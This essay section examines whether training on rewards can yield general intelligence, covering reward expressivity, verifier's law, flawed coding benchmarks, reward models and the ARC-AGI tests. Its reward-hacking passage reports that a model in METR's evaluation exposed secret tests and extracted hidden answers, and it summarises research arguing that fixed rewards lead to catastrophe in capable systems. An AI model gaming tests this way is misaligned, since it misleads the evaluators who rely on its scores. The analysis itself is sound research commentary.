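Go clearly has a suitable objective. AlphaZero received a reward of 0 after every move except the last, when it received 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. This reward directly measures the goal of the game, which is to win, and a program can instantly work out the winner from the final position. Researchers had earlier tackled openings, tactics and endgames separately, each with its own objective. AlphaZero learned all of them from the one reward, along with skills that nobody had formalised, such as balancing influence against territory.

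Silver, Sutton and colleagues expect something similar outside games. They propose that maximising almost any reward in a rich enough environment would produce the abilities people associate with intelligence. One of their examples is a machine that gets one point for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to recognise pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help and found a company.

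If they are right, engineers won't need a separate loss for persuasion or for understanding tides, but they will still need a reward for what they want done. The pebble collector would use persuasion to get pebbles, so a charity that wanted a good fundraising letter would have to find a way to reward good letters.

*Building artificial intelligence* (2021), a reply on the technology site TechTalks, calls the proposal "so vague as to be almost meaningless". This is harsh, but the proposal is hard to test. Silver and colleagues accept that a good reward-maximiser may need algorithms nobody has discovered yet, so no failure of an existing system counts against the proposal.

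Their suggestion for goals that people can't define is more practical. People can reward a system directly, by pressing a button or answering a survey, and so train it towards results they recognise only when they see them. This greatly widens the range of tasks with a usable reward, but it limits training to results people can judge, and to the speed at which they judge them.

### Goals that a simple reward can't express

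*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that the usual kind of reward, called a Markov reward, can't express every task. A Markov reward depends only on the present situation and the action taken, not on what happened before.

One of their examples is a robot on a grid of squares that must always move in the same direction, which can be up, down, left or right. Suppose that the robot may start on any square and that the reward can depend only on its position and its move. The reward must make all four behaviours optimal from every square, so each direction must be an optimal move on every square. All four moves are then equally good everywhere, and a robot that moves at random scores as much as one that goes straight.

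In a smaller example, a robot goes back and forth between two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each. Its task is to press different colours in the two rooms. The rewards are a for red and b for blue in the first room, and c for red and d for blue in the second. The acceptable totals for one round are a + d and b + c, and the unacceptable ones are a + c and b + d. The two acceptable totals add up to a + b + c + d, as do the two unacceptable ones. So if both acceptable totals are the highest possible, both unacceptable totals must be just as high.

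Such tasks aren't rare. Abel and colleagues generated tasks at random in tiny environments, typically with four situations and three actions, and in nearly every setting they tried, some tasks had no Markov reward. The proportion of these tasks was higher when the acceptable ways of behaving differed more from one another. They also found tasks that have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment a robot will operate in may therefore be unable to choose its reward in advance.

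The obvious remedy is to let the robot remember its last move, so that the move is part of its situation. One point for each repeated move then expresses the first task. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out which goals rewards can express when they may depend on the past. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between them. If these preferences obey four standard axioms of rational choice, a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gives every history a number, its utility, such that the preferred gamble always has the higher expected utility. The reward for an event is the amount by which it changes the utility of the history so far. With such a reward, the reward hypothesis is trivially true.

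But that reward may depend on the entire past, which makes it hard to compute and learn from. For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom. Under this axiom, putting the same event in front of two histories may shrink the difference in value between them, by a factor that depends only on the event, but may never reverse it. The two-room task breaks this axiom because blue is the better choice in the second room after red in the first, while red is better after blue.

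The four standard axioms also exclude some goals that sound reasonable, such as a delivery company's goal of making as many deliveries as possible while keeping the expected number of accidents to at most one a year.

| Plan | Expected deliveries per day | Expected accidents per year | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | yes |
| B | 150 | 2 | no |
| C | 50 | 0 | yes |
| Coin toss between A and C | 75 | 0.5 | yes |
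| Coin toss between B and C | 100 | 1 | yes |

The company prefers A to B, because B breaks the limit. But it prefers a coin toss between B and C to one between A and C, because both tosses are within the limit and the one with B brings more deliveries. No single score can reproduce both preferences, because if A scores higher than B, replacing B with A in the coin toss must raise the expected score. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with such limits can violate the axioms, though one could equally conclude that the company should reconsider its goal.

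In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object to combining several aims into any single number. A weighted sum can miss the best compromise. Suppose a fast taxi driver gets 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, a slow one gets 0 and 10, and a moderate one gets 4 and 4. No choice of weights puts the moderate driver first. With weights of one half, the totals are 5, 5 and 4, and shifting weight toward either aim raises one of the extremes above 5. Scoring each driver by the lower of the two ratings does put the moderate driver first, with scores of 0, 0 and 4, and still uses a single number. But no single number can represent a goal that puts safety first and considers speed only to break ties, when both vary continuously. A very large weight on safety comes close, which may be enough in practice. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) continues this line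 of work with goals that involve several aims, aversion to risk, or what an agent could do as well as what it does.

These results are a weak objection to premise 2, because most of the awkward goals become expressible once the reward can depend on more of the past or combine its parts in more complex ways. The positive theorems also give the premise only weak support, since they prove just that a suitable number exists for anyone with consistent preferences. A hospital's trustees might have consistent preferences among all its possible futures and still be unable to write down the utility of one of them.

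### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei observed that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku can take an hour to solve but a few seconds to check, and a site like Instagram takes years to build but only minutes to check that it works. According to Wei's "verifier's law", the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the result is to check, and AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to check.

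Wei breaks "easy to check" down into five conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many can be checked at once, the result of the check closely matches the real quality, and the check can rank solutions from worse to better, so that partial improvements count. Under these conditions, training can make many small adjustments, each based on a clear signal.

Andrej Karpathy gave a similar but shorter list in a November 2025 note, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. Karpathy's criterion is how far an AI can practise the task. The AI must be able to start again from the beginning and make many attempts, and an automatic process must reward each attempt. He expects networks to become extremely good at such tasks. His first requirement adds to Wei's list, since a surgeon's work can be easy to judge afterwards but impossible to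 restart.

Taken literally, the law has exceptions. Anyone can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them, so factorisation meets Wei's first four conditions. It fails the fifth, because a nearly correct guess scores no better than one that is far off. Wei points out that most benchmarks are also pass-or-fail, and that averaging over many problems turns this into a graded score. That works as long as the model solves some of the problems, but on the huge numbers used in ciphers, the average stays at zero. Factorisation is solvable given enough time, so the law holds only if "solvable" means "solvable by a feasible method", and nobody knows in advance which tasks meet that condition.

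The two lists do sort familiar tasks in a useful way.

| Task | Agreed standard | Quick, cheap check | Can start again | Credit for partial success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning at Go | yes | yes | yes | by averaging over games |
| Packing 11 hexagons into the smallest larger one | yes | yes | yes | yes, the size |
| Competition mathematics | yes | yes, with an answer key | yes | by averaging over problems |
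| Writing an essay | partly | no | yes | yes, but readers disagree |
| Designing a healthy diet | mostly | no, it takes years | with new volunteers | yes, but with much noise |
| Planning a ten-year pension reform | no | no | no | disputed |

AlphaEvolve, a Google system, has worked on the hexagon problem, among others. Language models propose programs, an automatic test scores them, and the best ones become starting points for further proposals. Wei calls this a clever form of guess-and-check. He also notes that AlphaEvolve can concentrate on a single problem, whereas ordinary machine learning has to do well on problems it hasn't seen. A method for packing 11 hexagons doesn't have to be useful for anything else. AlphaEvolve's successes are therefore good evidence of what a machine can do with a precise score, but they bear less on premise 1, which is about doing well in new cases.

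Competition mathematics is easy to check only because someone has already solved the problems and written down the answers. Wei sees this as an opportunity, since people can often make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand, such as writing an answer key or tests for a program. An answer key covers only the final answer, though, so a model that reaches it by bad reasoning still gets full marks.

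An essay can take longer to check than to write if someone has to verify every factual claim in it. Wei's example of a diet of only bison and broccoli takes a second to propose and years to test. The pension reform is even harder to test. Even after ten years, economists will see only what happened under the reform the government chose, and will disagree about how the alternatives would have turned out. They could train a model in a simulated economy, which runs fast and can be restarted at will. But training would then reward reforms that do well in the simulation, which itself rests on a disputed theory of the economy.

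### The forecast so far

Wei expected that within a few years AI would solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions. Scores on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, were very low at first, in 2025, but rose markedly within a year. This fits his forecast, although the few years he allowed are not over.

Benchmarks are a biased sample of tasks, as Wei more or less acknowledges. A test that is slow or controversial to mark rarely becomes popular, so nearly all well-known benchmarks meet his first four conditions. Progress on them is weak evidence about tasks that have no benchmark.

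In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied a task with no automatic score. They gave the research questions of two unpublished papers to agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference, with six days, $3,000 for running the model, and separate credits for experiments. Scientists who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would any submission.

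Both agents' papers failed, with marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering themselves, and also reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although 9 of 11 collaborators who predicted the outcome had expected them to get stuck in an endless loop of errors. Their judgement was much worse than their engineering. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no working signal existed, which a reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy. Neither agent used half of its budget for running the model.

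This division fits the law well. An agent can detect a crashed program within seconds, but it gets no signal when it gives up on a good idea too early. The fit isn't proof, because there were only two papers, and the graders had their own answers in mind and knew that a machine had written the papers. Deciding what to investigate also takes longer and depends more on originality than fixing a program does, so verifiability may not be the only cause. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but more capable models have appeared since.

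A reliable score for research would be hard to get even from people. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A model trained on one committee's decisions would learn a good deal about that committee's preferences.

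### Reward hacking

Translation metrics became less reliable once developers tuned their systems to them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cases where a machine raises its score in a way that defeats the score's purpose.

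A flaw in the score does more damage on harder tasks. Suppose that a set of tests for computer programs contains a bug, and that one attempt in 1,000 exploits it and passes without doing the job. If half of all attempts do the job properly, only about one pass in 500 exploits the bug, and training on the tests works well. If the task is so hard that only one attempt in 10,000 does it properly, ten passes in eleven exploit the bug. Training makes whatever passed more likely, so it will now mostly teach the model to exploit the bug. A score that is suitable for an easy task can therefore be useless for a hard one.

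METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, ran into this problem in June 2026 when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, called its time horizon. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in more of its attempts than any other public model METR had evaluated in the same test setup. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

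| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. METR was measuring the model, not training it, and notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. But developers also use automatic tests to supply the reward when they train models to write code. If a training run counted cheating attempts as successes, it would reinforce them.

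Not every system cheats when it can't succeed. Kirgis and colleagues looked for reward hacking in their research agents' work and found no significant case. The agents tended to start with attractive claims, then withdraw them when experiments didn't support them. This may be because there was no automatic score to exploit.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider rewards that depend only on outcomes. People can use these rewards to train a system to do things they don't know how to do themselves. A laboratory could reward a system for curing cancer without knowing the cure, whereas training by imitation requires someone who can already do the task. But human preferences are too complex to write down in full, so every such reward leaves something out. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, virtually any fixed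 reward of this kind leads to disaster once the system pursuing it is capable enough.

Marklund and colleagues compare two robots to explain why a poorly chosen goal is more dangerous in a more capable system. A robot with random settings falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that pursues a random goal rearranges the world to suit that goal, and the result is unlikely to include anything people value. A goal that contains only a little information about human preferences is not much better than a random one. They measure that information in bits and argue that a safe goal would need impractically many. They also prove that limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the disaster and produces valuable results.

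The theorem assumes a system that knows its environment and finds the best possible strategy, with a reward that nobody changes. Real developers notice problems and revise their rewards, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known cases of reward hacking are benign and that a revision usually fixes them. Their argument still matters because a loss can be suitable for a weak system and unsuitable for a strong one, so finding a loss for each task once isn't enough.

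### Tests that fail correct work

Programming is often the first example people give of a task that a machine can verify. In two reviews, OpenAI found many mistakes in the tests even after experts had checked them.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real faults in published software, each with tests that are supposed to pass only when a model has repaired the fault. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems and removing the bad ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 problems that one of its models had failed to solve consistently. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, which is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole set.

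The most common flaw was tests that accept only one way of writing the solution. In one problem, the tests load a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the description. A model can fix the bug completely and still fail because it chose a different name. In other problems, the tests check for fixes that weren't requested in the description.

A model can pass such tests if it has seen the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a setting that the tests needed but the description didn't require, and it correctly recalled the software version that introduced it. A good programmer who followed the description but left out that setting would have failed the tests.

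OpenAI recommended another set, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, and others are so lenient that an incomplete repair passes. The best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones to reach that score.

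None of this refutes premise 2, because a score doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Models improved enormously at programming while training on imperfect tests, and OpenAI found that its models can now help find bad tests on a scale that was impractical before. But the mistakes show that making a task verifiable can take a lot of work. If groups of experienced engineers can't easily produce reliable tests for small repairs to a program, a reliable score for a whole hospital is a long way off.

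### Training with a learned judge

When no program can check the answer, developers can train a second network, called a reward model, to judge it. People compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict which one they would choose, and its predictions then serve as the reward. This lets developers use a few thousand human judgements to score many more answers. But the reward model is still a proxy, as Marklund and colleagues point out, and a model trained on it can learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates.

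In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when a language model is trained against a learned reward model. Human judges are too slow for such an experiment, so the researchers used a large reward model as the true standard. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then trained a language model against the smaller ones. The small reward model's score kept rising, but the true score peaked and then fell. With more data and a larger reward model, training could continue for longer before the true score fell. Learned reward models are therefore suitable up to a point, and developers need an independent measure to know when they have reached it.

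A more recent approach replaces the overall verdict with a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer contains. For a question about sudden chest pain, a rubric might give 10 points for advice to call an ambulance and 5 for asking about other symptoms. An answer with only the first earns partial credit, 10 out of 15, or 0.67. A language model checks the answer against each item, which is easier than judging the answer as a whole.

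Anisha Gunjal and colleagues tried this in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), mainly on medical and scientific questions. On part of HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, models trained with their best method scored up to 28 per cent higher, in relative terms, than models trained on a single overall mark from the judge for each answer. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, which doctors write and a language model applies. The result is therefore good evidence that models can learn to satisfy a checklist, but only indirect evidence that patients would get better advice.

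The clearest success has been with mathematical proofs, which have no final answer to compare with a key and can take an expert hours to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek used marks from human experts to train a network to grade proofs and list their errors. It added a check on whether the listed errors were real, then used the grades as the reward for a network that writes proofs. DeepSeek reported that the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students.

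Proofs lacked a quick check, but mathematicians nearly always agree in the end on whether a proof is correct, so a network can learn to judge quickly what experts judge slowly. It is harder to see how this would work for essays, because experts disagree about them. Translation lies in between. One system trained partly on a learned metric scored very well on that metric, but people rated its translations poorly. To grade many kinds of professional work in its GDPval test, OpenAI itself relies on trained reviewers, which it admits takes a lot of resources.

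Neither a rubric nor a reward model can speed up a diet trial or a pension reform. Experts can write a checklist for a pension reform, but it will reflect their current theories of what makes a reform succeed, and even a model that satisfies it perfectly will repeat any errors in those theories. To do better, the model would need to learn from the outcomes of past pension reforms, and there have been few.

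Research is a more hopeful case, because models already seem better at judging it than at doing it. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues could send their drafts to a reviewing model that saw only the finished paper. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. One of its criticisms was that six failed attempts to find a signal don't show that no signal exists. The agent responded to this kind of criticism by adding caveats instead of trying something else.

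Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable judge of this kind could bring quick progress through training by reward. They can't tell whether they have one, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right both times. Another automatic reviewer had recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports. An agent trained to get that reviewer's approval would have had no incentive to improve on those drafts.

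## From many learned tasks to general intelligence

If premises 1 and 2 hold for everything people can do, then for translation, diagnosis, plumbing and every other skill, somebody can find a usable loss, collect the data and train a network that does the job well. Premise 3 is that such a method yields a generally intelligent system. But each task could be learnable by some system without any one system being able to learn them all, just as every lock in a city can have a key without there being a master key.

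### Putting the skills into one system

The easiest way to get from many systems to one is to bundle them. An engineer could put a thousand trained networks on one computer and add a program that sends each request to the right one. The bundle would be a single system that does every task on a fixed list. But general intelligence includes quickly learning tasks that aren't on the list. The bundle can't do a new task until engineers choose a loss, gather examples and train another network, so the engineers are still doing the part of the work that takes general intelligence.

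A single network that kept learning would avoid this, but training on a new task can make a network worse at tasks it has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Optimisation Is Not What You Need* (Ibias, 2025) claims to prove that every method that adjusts weights to reduce a loss must suffer from it. The line y = ax + b can be used to test this claim. Suppose training on one example, x = 0 with the answer 2, has left a = 0 and b = 2. The new task also has one example, x = 1 with the answer 5. Gradient descent on the new example alone raises a and b by equal amounts until they add up to 5, which gives a = 1.5 and b = 3.5. The model's answer for x = 0 is now 3.5 instead of 2, so it has forgotten the first task. But if training alternates between the two examples, it ends at a = 3 and b = 2, which gets both right.

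Ibias's proof excludes this outcome by assuming that two different settings of the weights can't give the same answers on the old examples. Here they do, since the answer for x = 0 is 2 whether a is 0 or 3. Forgetting is a real problem when a network learns tasks one after another, but it isn't inevitable. Ibias considers repeating old examples only a partial remedy, and it does require developers to keep the old data and pay to train on it again. Developers of language models largely avoid the problem by training on widely varied text all at once. This produces one network with many skills, but it doesn't show how well the finished network can learn a new one.

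### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

In his 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence", François Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like with enough training data or built-in knowledge. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) quotes his alternative, which is to measure how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. This measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it has had, and how far the new situations differ from that experience.

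Two chess players with the same rating have the same measured skill, but if one reached that rating after 500 games and the other after five million, the first looks far more intelligent on Chollet's measure. The first player may have played other board games for years, though, and she was born with a brain that evolution had already shaped, so a fair comparison has to count these advantages too.

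The learnability claim doesn't limit how much data counts as "enough data". It could be true of every human task even if each one took a million examples to learn, whereas many people learn a new job from a few dozen. Machines would then be skilled at the tasks they had been trained on, but none could cope with the first week of an unfamiliar job. Premise 3 therefore needs evidence that a system can learn new tasks from little experience, which a list of tasks that networks have mastered doesn't provide.

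### One loss, many abilities

Next-token prediction does produce some general ability. Language models learned to translate, summarise and write programs from the same loss, and although developers later trained them further on many such tasks, much of the ability was there before. Dario Amodei's example of an early model that continued a list of house sizes and prices is especially relevant. The model picked up the pattern from the list itself, without any change to its parameters, so in a small way it acquired a skill rather than using one it already had. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, the DeepMind researcher Adam Brown has similarly argued that the simple process of predicting tokens produces, at a massive scale, a complexity that people perceive as understanding.

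*Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) describes an older version of the inference: if one general-purpose method works on every narrow task the field tries it on, perhaps that method will finally lead to general intelligence. The Transformer seemed to be such a method. Engineers invented it for translation, and by 2022 it led the rankings in image classification, object detection and speech recognition, and was also used in driving and protein folding.

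Much of this record supports only the weaker of the two statements, because engineers usually trained a separate Transformer for each job. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins but can't recognise speech. Fishman and Hancox-Li distinguish a shared design from a foundation model, a single model that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. Only foundation models are evidence that one system can learn many things.

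Fishman and Hancox-Li also examine the hope that neural networks will become intelligent because they resemble brains. In 1998 the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly listed six minimum conditions for a biologically inspired network, and the networks of the time met two of them. Fishman and Hancox-Li find that little had changed by 2022, since researchers had adopted whatever worked, and the Transformer is not based on any biological model. This is a good reply to arguments based on the resemblance, but it doesn't weaken arguments based on results, because a machine might match the brain's abilities by different means.

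### Which tasks people tried

In *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?*, the computer scientist Adnan Darwiche (2017) argued that the successes of deep learning reveal more about the tasks than about the networks. Every behaviour, intelligent or not, is a function from what a system senses to what it does, and researchers had known for decades that networks can represent such functions. In the 2010s they discovered that some of these functions, such as the one that locates objects in certain kinds of photographs, are simple enough to fit into a network of practical size and to estimate from existing data. The functions for other tasks may or may not be this simple.

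The objection is strong largely because of how researchers choose their tasks. Suppose people care about 1,000 kinds of task, and 100 of them come with plenty of data and a clear score. Researchers try those 100 and succeed at 95. Because the 100 weren't a random sample, this 95 per cent success rate is compatible with failure at all of the other 900. The Transformer's early successes were on tasks of this kind. As Fishman and Hancox-Li note, they covered the most popular problems in the field, judged by how many people submitted results, and a problem rarely becomes popular without data and a score.

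Darwiche also complained that researchers had lowered the standard for success. Early work on translation served intelligence agencies, for which one mistake could cause a political crisis, so people judged a system by how far it fell short of a perfect translation. Web users were happy with the gist, and judged it by how much better it was than no translation. Telephone systems could also tolerate failure, because they could pass a caller they didn't understand to a human operator. Darwiche thought that the tasks networks had mastered were barely beyond animals, since dogs respond to speech and cats navigate better than self-driving cars. When people objected that no animal plays Go, he replied that AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the world champion, was more than a network fitted to data, because it combined networks with search, self-play and other techniques that researchers had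 worked on for fifty years.

Part of Darwiche's argument is now out of date. Evaluators now compare machine translation with the work of professionals, and they sometimes rate the best systems higher. Darwiche also asked whether any system that learned from text could pass a middle-school science test, and language models have since progressed to research-level mathematics.

His main argument is harder to assess, because it can be repeated after any success. If every new ability shows only that a task was simpler than people had thought, no record of achievement could ever support premise 3. The argument is worth little unless the hard tasks are named in advance. It is also weaker against language models than against the systems of 2017, because nobody picked the language models' tasks one at a time. Training on the web exposes a model to whatever people write about, which is still a selection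 of tasks but a far broader one.

In 2019 and early 2020, Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts about whether deep learning could lead to a system that performs like an average adult on tests of the mental abilities that jobs require. She asked them to name the obstacles, and the interviews produced 40 supposed limitations. One expert more or less stated the selection objection, saying that deep learning works for well-defined tasks with large amounts of labelled data and computing power, and that many tasks we care about aren't like that. Optimists tended to expect greater scale to solve the problems, while pessimists tended to think it would take new ideas.

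Both camps cited five areas in support of their views: abstraction, generalisation, models of cause and effect, planning, and learning by intervening in the world. Some of the 40 items now look dated, such as an insufficient ability to form grammatical sentences. The five areas have lasted better, partly because they are so broad. It is much harder to say what would count as mastering abstraction than to check whether a sentence is grammatical.

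### General and universal intelligence

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, called general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. He argued that the term is supposed to describe human intelligence, which is highly specialised. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly because they can't remember and search enough positions. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

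In an argument quoted by The Decoder, Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. But he wrote that "in the Turing Machine sense" a general system can learn "anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)", and that both brains and AI foundation models are approximate Turing machines. On chess, he thought it more telling that people had invented the game, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

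A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and a universal one can run any program it is given. A laptop is also universal, apart from its limited memory, but it can't do anything until somebody installs a program. The comparison with Turing machines shows only that a system can run any program, not that it can find the right one from examples.

No single program can learn literally everything that is computable. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a version of the following proof in the early 1960s. Given any program that always predicts the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones, we can build a sequence by repeatedly running the program on the digits so far and adding the opposite of its prediction. This procedure is itself a program, so the sequence is computable, but the predictor gets every digit wrong however long it goes on learning. Some program can predict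 any given computable sequence perfectly, including this one, by having the procedure for generating it built in.

More time and memory help only up to a point. Generating the troublesome sequence takes slightly more computation than the predictor uses, so a bigger predictor could learn it, but there is another sequence that the bigger predictor can't learn. This again supports only the weaker version of Hassabis's claim, that each computable task can be learned by some large enough learner. The time and memory needed may also be far more than anyone could obtain, as they are for breaking a well-designed cipher.

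However, nobody needs a machine that can predict a sequence constructed to defeat it, and people couldn't predict a sequence constructed to defeat them either. LeCun is right that human intelligence isn't universal, but it can be general without being universal, as Hassabis says. The Turing-machine argument gives little support to either side. Hassabis's example of the 747 is better evidence for his view, because it shows that people can learn to do things evolution cannot have prepared them for.

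In their February 2026 paper, Goldfeder, LeCun and two colleagues replied that people are not general in either sense. They argue that we can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems because our memory, time and attention are finite, and that we feel general because we can't perceive our own blind spots. The fraction is indeed tiny, but nearly all possible problems resemble lists of coin tosses, so it is little evidence of how well we handle the problems people actually have.

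They propose to replace general intelligence with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system would have it if it could learn to outdo people at anything important that they do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly the system adapts to new tasks, which they think is easier to assess than performance on an endless list of tests. They expect such systems to specialise because, they reason, an approach that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each.

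That argument would be decisive if tasks had nothing in common, but when tasks overlap, learning one helps with others. General language models, for example, have outdone most specialised translation systems. Chess is a better case for specialisation, because a small program that only plays chess can beat any person. The new name makes little difference to premise 3, since a system that could learn to surpass people at everything important would be at least as remarkable as one that merely matched them. The disagreement is mostly about what to call such a system and how to build it. LeCun doubts that language models will reach that level, and he and his colleagues favour systems that learn to predict the consequences of actions.

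*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026), a paper from the month before, gives the dispute a mathematical form. It argues that a claim of generality is undefined until someone specifies a family of tasks, how often each occurs, a measure of performance, and a budget of time, memory and data. A system's generality is then its average score, with each task weighted by its frequency. Suppose a model scores 1 on office work and 0.2 on repairs. The same model averages 0.92 if nine tenths of the tasks are office work, and 0.6 if half of them are.

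Majumdar also concludes that an arbitrarily small change in the tasks can destroy a system's generality. He allows two measures of "small", and how alarming the result is depends on which is used. If the change replaces one per cent of the tasks, an average score between 0 and 1 can fall by at most 0.01, though that may be enough to push the system below a fixed pass mark. If every task changes slightly, the average can collapse. Vision networks have shown this weakness, misidentifying the object in a photograph after alterations that hardly affect how a person sees it.

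Premise 3 concerns the tasks that people do, in roughly their usual proportions. Majumdar objects that people differ too much in culture, training and tools to serve as a standard. These differences do make the boundary of general intelligence vague, but many useful words have vague boundaries, and a machine that could learn any trade as fast as an average apprentice would clearly count as generally intelligent.

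### Learning to build what is missing

In *Response to Blake Richards*, Steven Byrnes draws the same distinction as Hassabis. He uses "general" as in "in general, Boston has nice weather", which can be true even if it sometimes rains. He says a general system may lack many skills as long as it can build things that have them.

Byrnes imagines the young mathematician John von Neumann with the scientific literature, a cluster of computers and thirty years for each problem. Von Neumann couldn't have folded proteins in his head, but he might have built a system that does it, and after that a robot traffic guard or a factory for new materials. These skills have almost nothing in common, but working out what kind of system would solve a problem, and then building it, is much the same work each time. A machine that could do this work but was bad at writing advertisements could train another machine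 to write them. Richards had remarked that human society already works this way, with specialists calling on one another, and had wondered whether such an arrangement would count as general intelligence. Byrnes has no doubt that it would.

This is the best repair of premise 3, because one system no longer has to learn every task. The bundle of a thousand networks would become general if it contained a network that could do the engineers' job. But the argument now depends on a single, very demanding skill that lacks a quick and reliable score. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could already do the engineering, but their judgement about which ideas to pursue was poor. Von Neumann is proof that a brain can have this skill, but no one has yet shown that training can give it to a network.

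### A test on unfamiliar games

Chollet published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, with his 2019 paper to test the learning of new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to complete a pattern or to let objects fall as if under gravity. Because the rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, memorised answers should be of little use. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these tests, scores stayed below 20 per cent for five years, until 2024.

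A system can learn to pass even such a test as a narrow skill. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-parameter network that the company trained from scratch on puzzles of this type. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one chip. The network solved about 76 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles, but only about 17 per cent of those in the harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. It has no other abilities. The result supports a warning in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) that these tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

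ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, instead consists of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The organisers had announced in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that it would require exploration, planning, memory and the ability to work out a goal. The test therefore covers two of Cremer's five areas, planning and intervention. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people, so blind guessing lowers it. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that people could solve every game, while the best AI system scored 0.50 per cent.

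The next models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. The organisers reviewed 160 recorded attempts and found models that abandoned a correct hypothesis or kept a wrong one. In one common failure, a model understood the immediate effect of an action but misunderstood the game as a whole.

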